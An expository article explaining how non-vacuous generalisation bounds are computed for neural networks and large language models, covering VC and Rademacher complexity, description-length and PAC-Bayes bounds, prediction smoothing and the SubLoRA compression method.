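# Non-vacuous generalisation bounds for large language models, and what they show about learned patterns

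## What a generalisation bound says and when it is vacuous

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error that a trained model will make on new data. It combines the model's error on data already in hand with a measure of the complexity of either the model or the family of models from which training picked it. The theory goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. For a long time, bounds for large neural networks were vacuous, such as a limit of 900% on the share of images a classifier gets wrong, which rules nothing out. Since the end of 2023, researchers have computed informative bounds for large language models, mostly by showing that the model, or what it learned, can be rebuilt from a short description.

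### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary, and V is its size. Many experiments in this literature use OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur side by side. A frequent word ends up as one token, and the model can still spell out any string. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

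The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss in bits per token. The loss on one token is minus log base 2 of the probability the model gave it, and the model's loss is the average over all the tokens predicted. For example, suppose that in the sentence "The ship sailed at dawn.", after "The", a model gives "ship" a probability of 1/256, "sailed" 1/16, "at" 1/8, "dawn" 1/8 and the full stop 1/4. The losses are 8, 4, 3, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 20 bits over five tokens, or 4 bits per token. This is the same loss as picking each time among 2⁴ = 16 equally likely tokens. Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every token in the text probability 1 would have a loss of zero.

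Papers on bounds mostly call this quantity bits per dimension, or BPD. Training software usually takes natural logarithms and so reports the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Raschka's worked values in *next token prediction* give a loss of 0.693 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 nats for a probability of 0.01. In either unit, the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is about 30 bits for a token to which the model gave a one-in-a-billion chance.

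### Risk on the sample and risk on everything else

Suppose someone draws a random sample of documents from a source, such as web pages linked on Reddit. A model's empirical risk is its average loss on that sample. Its population risk is its expected loss on a fresh document from the same source. Nobody can compute the population risk exactly, because nobody has the whole source. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk.

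If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, the gap is small, because the average over many independent draws lies close to the expectation. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained model, because training chooses the model to suit the sample. If 1,024 people each guess the outcomes of ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right, and that person's chance of guessing the eleventh is still one half. Training searches far more candidates for one with a good record on the sample, so part of that record may also be luck.

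A generalisation bound adds a charge for the search. All the bounds for language models have the same outline:

> With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, population risk ≤ empirical risk + complexity term.

The number δ, chosen in advance, is a small upper limit on the probability that an unusual sample makes the inequality fail. With δ = 0.05, the inequality fails for at most one sample in twenty. The complexity term grows with the size of the search, however that is measured, and shrinks as the sample grows, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the version most used for language models, in which expected risk is at most empirical risk plus the model's compressibility, meaning the length of its shortest available description.

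A generalisation bound applies only to the distribution that the sample came from, so a bound computed on web pages guarantees nothing about medical records. The bound assumes that old and new data are drawn independently from one distribution, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call a substantial assumption of the "uniformity of nature". Assuming independence is also a problem for text, because the tokens in a document depend on one another.

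Measuring the loss on held-out text usually gives a much tighter estimate of a model's population risk than a bound computed from the training sample. The reason to compute such a bound is to explain why the model generalises. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, argue that an explanation must name a property of the network and derive from it that the error is small. A derivation that shows only that the error is at most 1 does not explain generalisation, however plausible the property sounds.

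### The threshold

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than the loss from uniform random guessing, or than the largest possible loss. An image classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1, and Dziugaite and Roy count any bound above that as vacuous. Bits per token have no maximum, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, compare their bounds with guessing. A guesser who gives every token the probability 1/V has a loss of log₂ V bits on every token. For GPT-2 that is log₂ 50,257 = 15.62 bits per token, so guessing would give the sentence about the ship a total loss of 78 bits instead of 20.

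The same papers often bound a second loss, the top-k error, which is the share of positions where the actual next token is not among the model's k most probable tokens. Random guessing has a top-k error of 1 − k/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is 99.998% for k = 1 and 99.80% for k = 100, so an upper bound of 99% would already be non-vacuous for either k.

Since the threshold depends on V, a bound in bits is hard to interpret without the vocabulary size. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold of 14.97 bits for Meta's LLaMA2 models and 4.86 bits for models of antibody sequences, whose vocabulary has 29 entries. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives 17.97 bits for Google's Gemma-2B. A bound of 5 bits per token would be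 vacuous for the antibody models but a strong result for GPT-2.

The threshold is also easy to beat. A guesser who ignores the context but knows that "the" is more common than "zygote" does better than uniform guessing. A non-vacuous bound can still lie far above the loss it limits. The best bound of Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues for a heavily compressed GPT-2 was 12.12 bits per token, while the same model's measured loss on validation text was 10.53. These figures correspond to choosing among about 4,450 and 1,480 equally likely tokens. The same architecture trained in the ordinary way had a validation loss of 4.35 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 20 tokens, but its bound was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. A vacuous bound therefore means that this particular argument has failed to show anything about the model, and is no evidence that the model generalises badly.

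### Why bounds on the whole model class fail

The classical complexity term measures the richness of the model class, which for a neural network is the set of all functions it can produce with different weights. One measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number d such that, for some set of d points, the class can produce all 2ᵈ ways of labelling them with two labels. Straight lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but they can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For a sample of n examples, the resulting bound on the gap is of order √(d log n / n).

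The other common measure is Rademacher complexity. Attach a random label, +1 or −1, to each point of the sample, find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, and record the average agreement:

> Rademacher complexity = average over random labels σ of [ the largest value, over h in the class, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

For functions that output +1 or −1, a value near 0 means the class cannot fit noise, and a value of 1 means it can fit any noise perfectly. The bound adds twice this value to the empirical risk, plus a small term that depends on δ.

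The VC bound is vacuous for networks of practical size. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension of a network with W parameters in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W, so it grows with both parameter count and depth. Dziugaite and Roy worked with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A first layer of 72 units has more weights (72 × 784 = 56,448) than there are images, which is enough to make the bound vacuous. Their smallest single-layer network had 471,000 parameters. Substituting that number for d gives a gap of about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The best known upper limit on that network's VC dimension was even larger, at 26 million.

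Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether the class is huge only on paper, with training on real inputs reaching just a small, well-behaved part of it. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained ordinary networks on the result without changing any settings. Although the labels no longer had any relation to the images, the networks still fitted them.

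| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

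All rows are without weight decay or random cropping, two standard methods for reducing overfitting. Every network reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels. Fitting the random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without these methods and about 90% with them.

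The damage to class-based bounds follows in two steps. The Inception network's gap was about 14 percentage points on real labels and 90 on random ones. A VC bound holds for every possible relation between images and labels, including no relation, so its complexity term has to be at least about 0.9 to cover the random case. But the term depends only on the architecture and the sample size, which are the same in both runs, so it is at least 0.9 for the real labels too. Rademacher complexity fares no better, since fitting random labels is exactly what it measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must be close to 1 for such networks, which is the largest value it can take. (CIFAR-10 has ten labels and these definitions assume two, but Dziugaite and Roy saw the same thing with two: a network trained on random binary labels for MNIST had a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%.)

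Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this also rules out the hope that training reaches only a simple set of functions in the class. If it did, it would have failed to fit the random labels, leaving a high training error. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives counterexamples to a more refined hope, that a bound would be useful if it covered only the classifiers that gradient descent actually outputs. In these examples, all of those classifiers have test error below some small ε, but a two-sided bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for all of them at once cannot guarantee a test error below 1 − ε.

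*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* reports that VC and Rademacher bounds often put the error rate above 100% for language models too. Unlike these image classifiers, language models typically train for one pass over the corpus or less, and the corpus often has more tokens than the model has parameters. OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training set, has about nine billion tokens, while the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. But the classical theorems need independent examples, and the independent units here are documents. GPT-2's own training set had only about eight million documents, far fewer than the model's parameters.

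Large networks do generalise when trained on real labels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the random-label result to show that bounds based on the architecture alone are too weak, and that a useful bound must also use something else, such as compression or a prior (weights over the possible models, fixed before seeing the data). Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiment that a measure cannot explain generalisation if it comes out the same on real and randomised data. Wilson replies that bounds with a prior pass this test and had existed for decades, so nothing needed rethinking. Dziugaite and Roy's results support the claim that such bounds can pass the test. Using a prior centred on the network's random starting weights, they obtained an error bound of 16.1% for a network trained on the true MNIST labels, and a vacuous 135% for the same design trained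 on random labels. The 16.1% bound is still several times the error of about 3% on held-out images, so it did not fully explain how well the network generalised.

### Regularities or a stored corpus

A language model flexible enough to fit random labels could in principle reach a low loss by storing its training text, and language models do reproduce some training passages word for word. The extreme case is a lookup table that completes every training document perfectly and guesses uniformly on anything else. Its empirical risk is close to zero and its population risk is close to log₂ V, so no correct bound for it can fall below the threshold except on a very unlikely training sample. A non-vacuous bound therefore rules out the lookup table, but not a model that has stored many passages and also predicts new text tolerably well, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Lotfi, Finzi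 and colleagues computed their bounds to investigate whether a model with billions of parameters learns regularities that hold in text it was never trained on or mostly stores its corpus.

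## Bounds from the length of a model's description

Most bounds for language models rest on a theorem that limits a model's generalisation gap in terms of the length of the model's description. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a lookup table that completes every training document, because the table's description is about as long as the documents themselves. The idea dates from the 1980s, and the proof is short. The version below follows Lotfi and colleagues' 2024 paper on language models.

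### One model, then every model at once

Take a model h that somebody fixed before drawing the sample. Write R(h) for its population risk and R̂(h) for its empirical risk on m independent examples, and suppose that the loss on any example lies in an interval of width Δ. For an error rate, Δ = 1. (The loss in bits per token has no maximum, so it needs prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, before any of this applies.) Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how often the sample makes the model look much better than it is:

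> The probability that R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t is at most exp(−2mt²/Δ²).

For an error rate measured on a million examples, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = 0.0012. So in at least 95% of such samples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by less than 0.12 percentage points.

Training picks its model with the sample in view, so the inequality doesn't cover the result. The way round this is to prove a limit for every model that training could have produced, all at the same time. Before seeing the sample, spread a total weight of at most one over the possible models, and call the weight of each model P(h). These weights are the prior. The permitted probability of failure is δ in total, and each model gets the share δP(h) as its own failure budget. Setting exp(−2mt²/Δ²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives a separate margin for each model, with natural logarithms:

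> t(h) = Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m ]

The last step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The budgets add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ no model at all exceeds its margin, and the trained model, being one of them, doesn't either:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once: R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2m ]

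The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates searched, because P(h) enters only through its logarithm. If training picks from 1,000 candidates of equal weight, the margin in the example rises from 0.0012 to 0.0022. But a neural network has far more than 1,000 possible settings, so whether the bound is useful depends on how much weight the prior gave to the setting that training found.

The proof needs a finite or countable list of models. Lotfi and colleagues note that neural networks meet this requirement because they are computer programs. Their weights are usually thought of as real numbers, but a computer stores them with finite precision, so a given architecture has only finitely many possible networks.

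### Turning a code into a prior

A code for models gives a natural way to set the weights. Suppose the code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a decoder reading a stream of bits always knows where one codeword ends. The four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 are an example. Kraft's inequality states that in any such code the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most one. To see why, generate a stream of bits by tossing a fair coin. The stream begins with a particular codeword of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and it can't begin with two different codewords, so these probabilities add up to at most one. (In the example they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.)

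This is the condition that a prior has to meet. If a model with a codeword of ℓ bits is given the weight 2^(−ℓ), log 1/P(h) becomes ℓ log 2, and the bound then depends on the number of bits in the description per example in the sample. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, calls a result of this kind an Occam bound, after the advice to prefer simple explanations. It works because there are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of k bits or less, so if k is small compared with the sample, it is unlikely that any of them fits the sample well by luck.

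Most of the papers on language models use the Solomonoff prior, P(h) = 2^(−K(h))/Z. Here K(h) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs h and marks its own end. Z is the sum of all the terms 2^(−K(h)). Kraft's inequality makes Z at most one, so dividing by it cannot lower any of the weights. Lotfi and colleagues give the program the network's architecture as an input that doesn't count towards its length, so the program has to encode only the network's weights and any settings the researchers tuned.

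No algorithm can compute K(h) for every h. Some short programs run for ever, and there is no general way to tell these from programs that will eventually halt and output the model. But the bound only needs an upper limit on K(h), and any real compressor supplies one. If a compressor squeezes the model into a file of C(h) bits, then the file together with the decompressor is a program that rebuilds the model, and so

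> log 1/P(h) ≤ K(h) log 2 ≤ C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h)

The decompressor adds nothing to the description length because it counts as part of the language, which is fixed beforehand. The term 2 log C(h) accounts for stating the length of the file, since an ordinary file doesn't mark its own end. The bound on the risk remains true if K(h) is replaced with a larger number, but it becomes looser, so a bad compressor can make it useless.

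Papers differ in how many bits they add to encode the file's length. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) adds a flat 72 bits, which is enough for any file of up to 2⁶⁴ bytes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses the Elias delta code, a compact code for whole numbers that marks its own end. For a file of 100,000 bits it adds 25 bits, compared with about 33 for the formula above. The difference matters only when the whole description is very short.

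### How many bits are affordable

With a million examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits (about 12 kilobytes) has a log 1/P(h) of about 69,300. Dividing by 2m = 2,000,000 and taking the square root gives 0.186, so the generalisation gap is at most about 0.19. The confidence level hardly matters, because log 1/δ is only 3 and would rise only to 14 for a failure probability of one in a million. For an error rate, the bound on the gap is roughly 0.59 times the square root of the number of compressed bits per example.

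A network with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, takes nearly two billion bits to describe if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. The gap is then about 26, when the loss itself can't exceed 1. Even at one bit per parameter, the gap is still 6.6. To get it below 1, the description must shrink to about 2.9 million bits, or one bit for every 43 parameters, and a non-vacuous bound needs fewer still. So most of the parameters have to be derived from something shorter than a list of their values, however coarsely those values are stored.

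Whether a short description exists depends on the data, so the theorem passes the random-label test that the Vapnik–Chervonenkis and Rademacher bounds failed. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network which fits random labels cannot be compressible. If each of m images gets a random label from ten categories, the list of labels takes m log₂ 10, or about 3.32m, bits to write down. Almost no such list has a noticeably shorter description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Anyone who has the images can recover the list from a network that labels them all correctly, so the network's description must also take about 3.32m bits. Putting that length into the formula gives a gap of 1.07 for any m, which is vacuous, as it should be. For real labels, the same architecture may have a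 much shorter description, and then the bound can be informative.

### Distributions over models

The theorem is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester introduced in 1999. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a distribution Q over models: for each prediction, one draws a fresh model from Q and uses that. Both risks become averages over Q. The complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, KL(Q‖P), which is the average under Q of log Q(h)/P(h). Lotfi and colleagues quote this form in the 2022 paper:

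> average R ≤ average R̂ + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) ]

If Q puts all its weight on a single model, KL(Q‖P) equals log 1/P(h), and the PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the description-length bound with slightly larger small terms. In the 100,000-bit example, these are 18.8 instead of 3.0, compared with 69,300 for the description length. Seldin (2025), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, calls the Occam bound "the little brother of PAC-Bayes".

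Spreading Q over many models can save bits. If a network works just as well when its weights move a little, a description of its exact weights contains detail that makes no difference. The divergence excludes this detail because it equals the average number of bits needed to code a random draw from Q using the prior, minus the entropy of Q, which measures how widely Q is spread over models. Q also can't be a single point if the prior is a continuous density over real-valued weights, because each point then has prior probability zero and would take infinitely many bits to describe.

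Neither reason is strong for a language model whose weights come from a short list of allowed values. The model is then one codeword with a definite prior weight. It is also the model that people will run, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound for a spread-out Q limits only the average risk of many perturbed copies, not the risk of the unperturbed model at the centre. Lamb and colleagues restrict themselves to single models for this reason, because a company that checks outputs with a safety judge normally deploys one fixed judge. They give up the deduction, which was about a fifth of the description length for the image networks below.

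### Fixing the prior in advance

The proof requires only that the prior, which sets the failure budgets, be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. The prior need not be a correct belief about the world, and McAllester stresses that the theory assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution of the data. If the code cannot briefly express any regularity in the data, no short model will fit them and the bound will be large, but it will still hold.

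This answers an old worry about Occam's razor, that preferring simple hypotheses makes sense only if the truth is simple. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends the preference without claiming that nature is simple. He argues that whoever wants a guarantee that training error indicates true error has to give up some fit for simplicity. His argument concerns classes of classifiers with a small Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, but the same reasoning applies to short codes.

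The bound covers all models at once, so it holds for any training algorithm and any number of passes over the data. In their 2022 experiments, Lotfi and colleagues trained the same network on MNIST twice, once by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches, and once using the full training set at every step. The best error bounds were 11.55% and 11.20% respectively. They take this as evidence that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which some theorists credit with good generalisation, isn't needed to explain it.

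Researchers may also train many models and keep the one with the best bound, as long as the description records the choice. Recording one of N options takes log₂ N bits, rounded up. The 2022 experiments varied the learning rate, the number of trainable dimensions, the number of allowed weight values and their starting positions. The full grid has only 720 combinations, so recording the choice takes ten bits. Dziugaite and Roy used an equivalent method to choose the variance of their prior. They fixed a list of possible variances before training, divided δ among them, and picked one after training.

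The theorem doesn't apply if somebody designs the code after seeing the data. Suppose a researcher trains a model and then assigns it the single bit 0. The code is prefix-free and the description is one bit long, so the formula yields a gap close to zero, even if the model is a lookup table. The error is that the researcher used the sample to decide which model would receive much of the allowed failure probability. Subtler versions of this mistake are easy to make. A random starting point for the weights adds nothing to the description length if its seed was fixed in advance, but if someone tried fifty seeds, the description has to include which one they chose. A pretrained starting point adds nothing only if its training data didn't include the sample. Strictly, an architecture that became popular because it does well on a certain benchmark isn't independent of that benchmark either, though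 the number of bits involved is probably small.

One valid way to learn a prior from data is to split the sample, train on one part, and compute the bound on the other with a prior centred on the trained network. This makes the bounds far tighter. For Lotfi and colleagues, the MNIST bound fell from 11.6% to 1.4%, and the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6%. But they found that the best description of the remaining change to the network was almost empty. All the learning had gone into the prior, which the bound does not constrain, so the bound had reduced to Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model on held-out data. They therefore argue for priors that use no training data when the aim is explanation.

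The probability in the bound also refers to the procedure, because it is taken over samples not yet drawn. Sterkenburg cautions that such a guarantee doesn't by itself justify the statement "given this sample, the risk is probably below the limit". That takes a further step of reasoning, for instance that either the risk is below the limit or the sample was a rare one.

### The image classifiers

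Researchers first got informative numbers out of these theorems on image classification, where examples are independent and the loss is an error rate.

Dziugaite and Roy used a distribution over networks that tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They trained a network in the ordinary way, replaced each weight with a normal distribution around its trained value, and then ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting both the centres and the widths of the distributions. Wider distributions lower the divergence but raise the error. For the network with the 16.1% bound, the training error rose from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the divergence fell to 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits for 471,000 parameters. On random labels the divergence stayed at 201,131 nats. Across six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, so a sevenfold increase in size made fairly little difference.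 The method requires a special optimisation after training, and the guarantee is only for a network that adds fresh noise to its weights at every prediction.

Zhou and colleagues used ordinary compression software. They took LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, and removed all but 1.5% of its weights. They stored the rest with 4 bits each, along with a compressed list of their positions. This came to 8.1 KB, which they reduced by 1.9 KB by allowing for noise in the weights. The resulting bound for all ten digits was 46%. They also obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. The bound was 96.5% for a small network called MobileNet, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. The bound on the top-5 error was 89%. These results depended on Olivier Catoni's inequality, which is tighter than Hoeffding's. The square-root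 formula above gives more than 120% for the same ImageNet figures.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the link between overfitting and description length. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels and then removed weights. They could remove half the weights from every network with almost no drop in training accuracy, even from the one trained on purely random labels. When they removed more than half, accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels. So being able to remove many weights doesn't by itself show that a network has learned something general.

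In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues got much shorter descriptions by restricting training from the start. They write the D weights of the network as

> θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is here a fixed random matrix (not the prior), and w is a vector of only d numbers. A seed generates θ₀ and P, so the description needs only w. For MNIST, w had 1,000 entries with seven allowed values. Training learned the seven values too, and arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values than on rare ones, packed everything into 0.38 KB. With the same coding but deletion of weights in place of the random subspace, the bound was 47.9% instead of 11.6%. SubLoRA, the method behind the first bounds for language models, builds on this construction.

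| Data | Work | Complexity charged | Bound on error | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, two classes | Dziugaite and Roy | 0.9 KB | 16.1% | 50% |
| MNIST, ten classes | Zhou and colleagues | 6.2 KB | 46% | 90% |
| MNIST, ten classes | Lotfi and colleagues | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Lotfi and colleagues | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 99% |
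| ImageNet | Zhou and colleagues | 350 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Lotfi and colleagues | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 99.9% |

All of these use priors that are independent of the training images. (The text of the 2022 paper gives 94.1% for ImageNet, and its table 93.5%.)

The bounds also depend on structure in the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network, which detects the same local features everywhere in an image, had a shorter description and a better bound than a fully connected network, though both had 500,000 parameters. Shuffling the pixels, which destroys local features, removed the convolutional network's advantage. When the labels were shuffled instead, every bound was 100%.

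Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that a bound of this sort can be tight without correctly explaining why a network generalises. They recomputed the 2022 bounds with varying amounts of training data. The compressed network's training error was large and rose towards the test error as the sample grew, whereas ordinary networks reach a training error near zero. They conclude that the bound arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than whatever makes the original network generalise. The complexity KL(Q‖P) also stayed almost flat as the sample grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

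The flat complexity is less damaging than it looks, because the code describes the d entries of w, and its length can hardly change while d stays the same. When Lotfi and colleagues chose d separately for each dataset, the length rose from 0.4 KB for MNIST to 46.3 KB for ImageNet. The objection about training error is harder to answer. A 46.3 KB description adds at most about 33 percentage points to the bound on ImageNet, so a bound of 93.5% implies that the compressed network misclassified roughly 60% or more of its training images. The theorem's guarantee covers only that network, not the far more accurate one that people would actually use. The 2022 paper lists this among its limitations, and leaves open whether a compressed model's performance can be used to bound that of the original.

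## The first bounds for language models, with documents as the sample

The description-length theorem is much harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers, because tokens depend on one another, the loss has no maximum, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. In December 2023 Lotfi and colleagues posted a paper that dealt with all three problems and gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They used OpenWebText as training data and presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

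### Whole documents as examples

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and the tokens in a document are not independent. The token "York" is far more likely than usual after "New", and a page that repeats one sentence a hundred times provides about as much evidence as the sentence alone. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treat each document as one example, whose loss is the average over its tokens.

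A document-level bound assumes that the documents are independent draws, but the tokens within a document may depend on one another in any way. Each document contributes a single average, so a short document counts as much as a long one.

The drawback is a much smaller sample. OpenWebText has about nine billion tokens but only about eight million documents, so the m under the square root is smaller by a factor of about 1,100. That makes the complexity term about 34 times larger than if every token were an independent example. The smallest GPT-2 has about 15 parameters for each document. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

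### Prediction smoothing

The theorem also needs a loss that stays within an interval of known width Δ. If a model gives one token a probability of zero and that token occurs, the average loss is infinite, and no finite sample can show that this will never happen on new text. The solution of Lotfi and colleagues is to change the model's predictions slightly, by mixing them with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary:

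> p_h(token | context) = (1 − α) p_θ(token | context) + α/V

where p_θ is the original network's prediction and α is a number between 0 and 1. This is prediction smoothing. No token can now have a probability below α/V, so the loss on a token is at most log₂(V/α). No token can have a probability above 1 − α + α/V either, so the loss never quite reaches zero. The distance between the two extremes is

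> Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α)

A document's average loss lies in the same interval as the losses on its tokens, so the theorem applies to the smoothed model, though not to the original one. The top-k error needs no smoothing because it always lies between 0 and 1.

The choice of α is a trade-off. Smoothing takes a little probability away from good predictions, which adds at most −log₂(1 − α) bits to the loss on any token. A larger α therefore raises the empirical risk, but it also narrows Δ, which multiplies the square root in the bound. Here is how that works out with GPT-2's vocabulary if the square root equals 0.08, which is roughly its size in the experiments below:

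| α | Most that smoothing adds to the loss (bits) | Δ (bits) | 0.08 × Δ (bits) | Total (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 15.62 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 18.79 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 22.25 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 25.58 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 28.90 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

This worst-case total is smallest when α is about 0.08 here, and in general when α roughly equals the square root. A model with a longer description therefore needs heavier smoothing. Smoothing may raise the loss by less than the table suggests, because it lowers the loss on any token that the network gave a probability below 1/V.

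Lotfi and colleagues tried a grid of values for α and kept the best, which leaves the bound valid if the description records the choice. Finzi and colleagues later replaced the search with a formula. Setting α to about C/(1 + C), where C is the factor that multiplies Δ in the bound, keeps the smoothed loss plus CΔ below the unsmoothed loss plus C log V + √(2C), in nats. If the loss could never exceed that of a uniform guess, the penalty would be C log V alone. An unbounded loss therefore adds at most √(2C), or about 0.4 nats when C is 0.08.

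### Measuring the loss on 10,000 documents

The right-hand side of the bound contains the model's average loss on the full training sample. Computing it means running the network over nine billion tokens, and doing so again for every candidate whose bound the researchers want to compare. Lotfi and colleagues evaluate only 10,000 randomly chosen training documents and pay for the shortcut with one more margin:

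> R(h) ≤ R̂ₙ(h) + Δ √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ₁) / 2m ] + Δ √[ (log 1/δ₂) / 2n ]

R̂ₙ(h) is the average loss on the n documents in the subsample, m is still the number of documents in the whole training set, and δ₁ and δ₂ add up to δ.

The first square root comes from the description-length theorem and covers the step from the full training set to new documents. The second covers the step from the subsample to the full training set. It needs only Hoeffding's inequality, with no description-length term, because the subsample is drawn at random after the model is finished, so the model can't have been fitted to that particular draw.

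With n = 10,000, δ₂ close to 0.05 and α = 0.1, the extra margin is 0.23 bits per token. Subsampling cuts the number of documents to process by a factor of 800. Treating the 10,000 documents as the whole sample would have made the description-length term about 28 times larger and the bound too loose to be useful.

### SubLoRA

What remains is the description length. SubLoRA (subspace-enhanced low-rank adaptation) shortens it by restricting training in two ways at once.

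Engineers normally use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to fine-tune a trained model by training fewer parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin, trainable matrices. A square matrix with 768 rows and columns, the width of the smallest GPT-2, has 589,824 entries. At rank 4, the thin matrices are 768 × 4 and 4 × 768 and have 6,144 entries in total. Lotfi and colleagues use LoRA to pretrain from scratch, so the frozen matrices hold random numbers instead of a trained model's weights.

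This is still too much to describe. Even at rank 1, the thin matrices for all the weight matrices in the twelve layers of the smallest GPT-2 contain 147,456 numbers. So SubLoRA doesn't train these numbers directly. It strings them together into one long vector and generates that vector from a much shorter one, w, using the random-subspace method from the 2022 image experiments:

> θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

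As before, a seed generates θ₀ and the random matrix P, and training adjusts only w. The two thin matrices both depend on w and are multiplied together, so, unlike in 2022, the network's weights are not a linear function of w. Weights outside the matrices chosen for LoRA keep their random starting values.

With 147,456 LoRA entries and, say, 40,000 entries in w, P would have 5.9 billion entries if the computer stored it in full. The researchers instead build P as a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one small matrix by every entry of another. In this example, the computer only needs to store two random matrices of 76,800 entries each.

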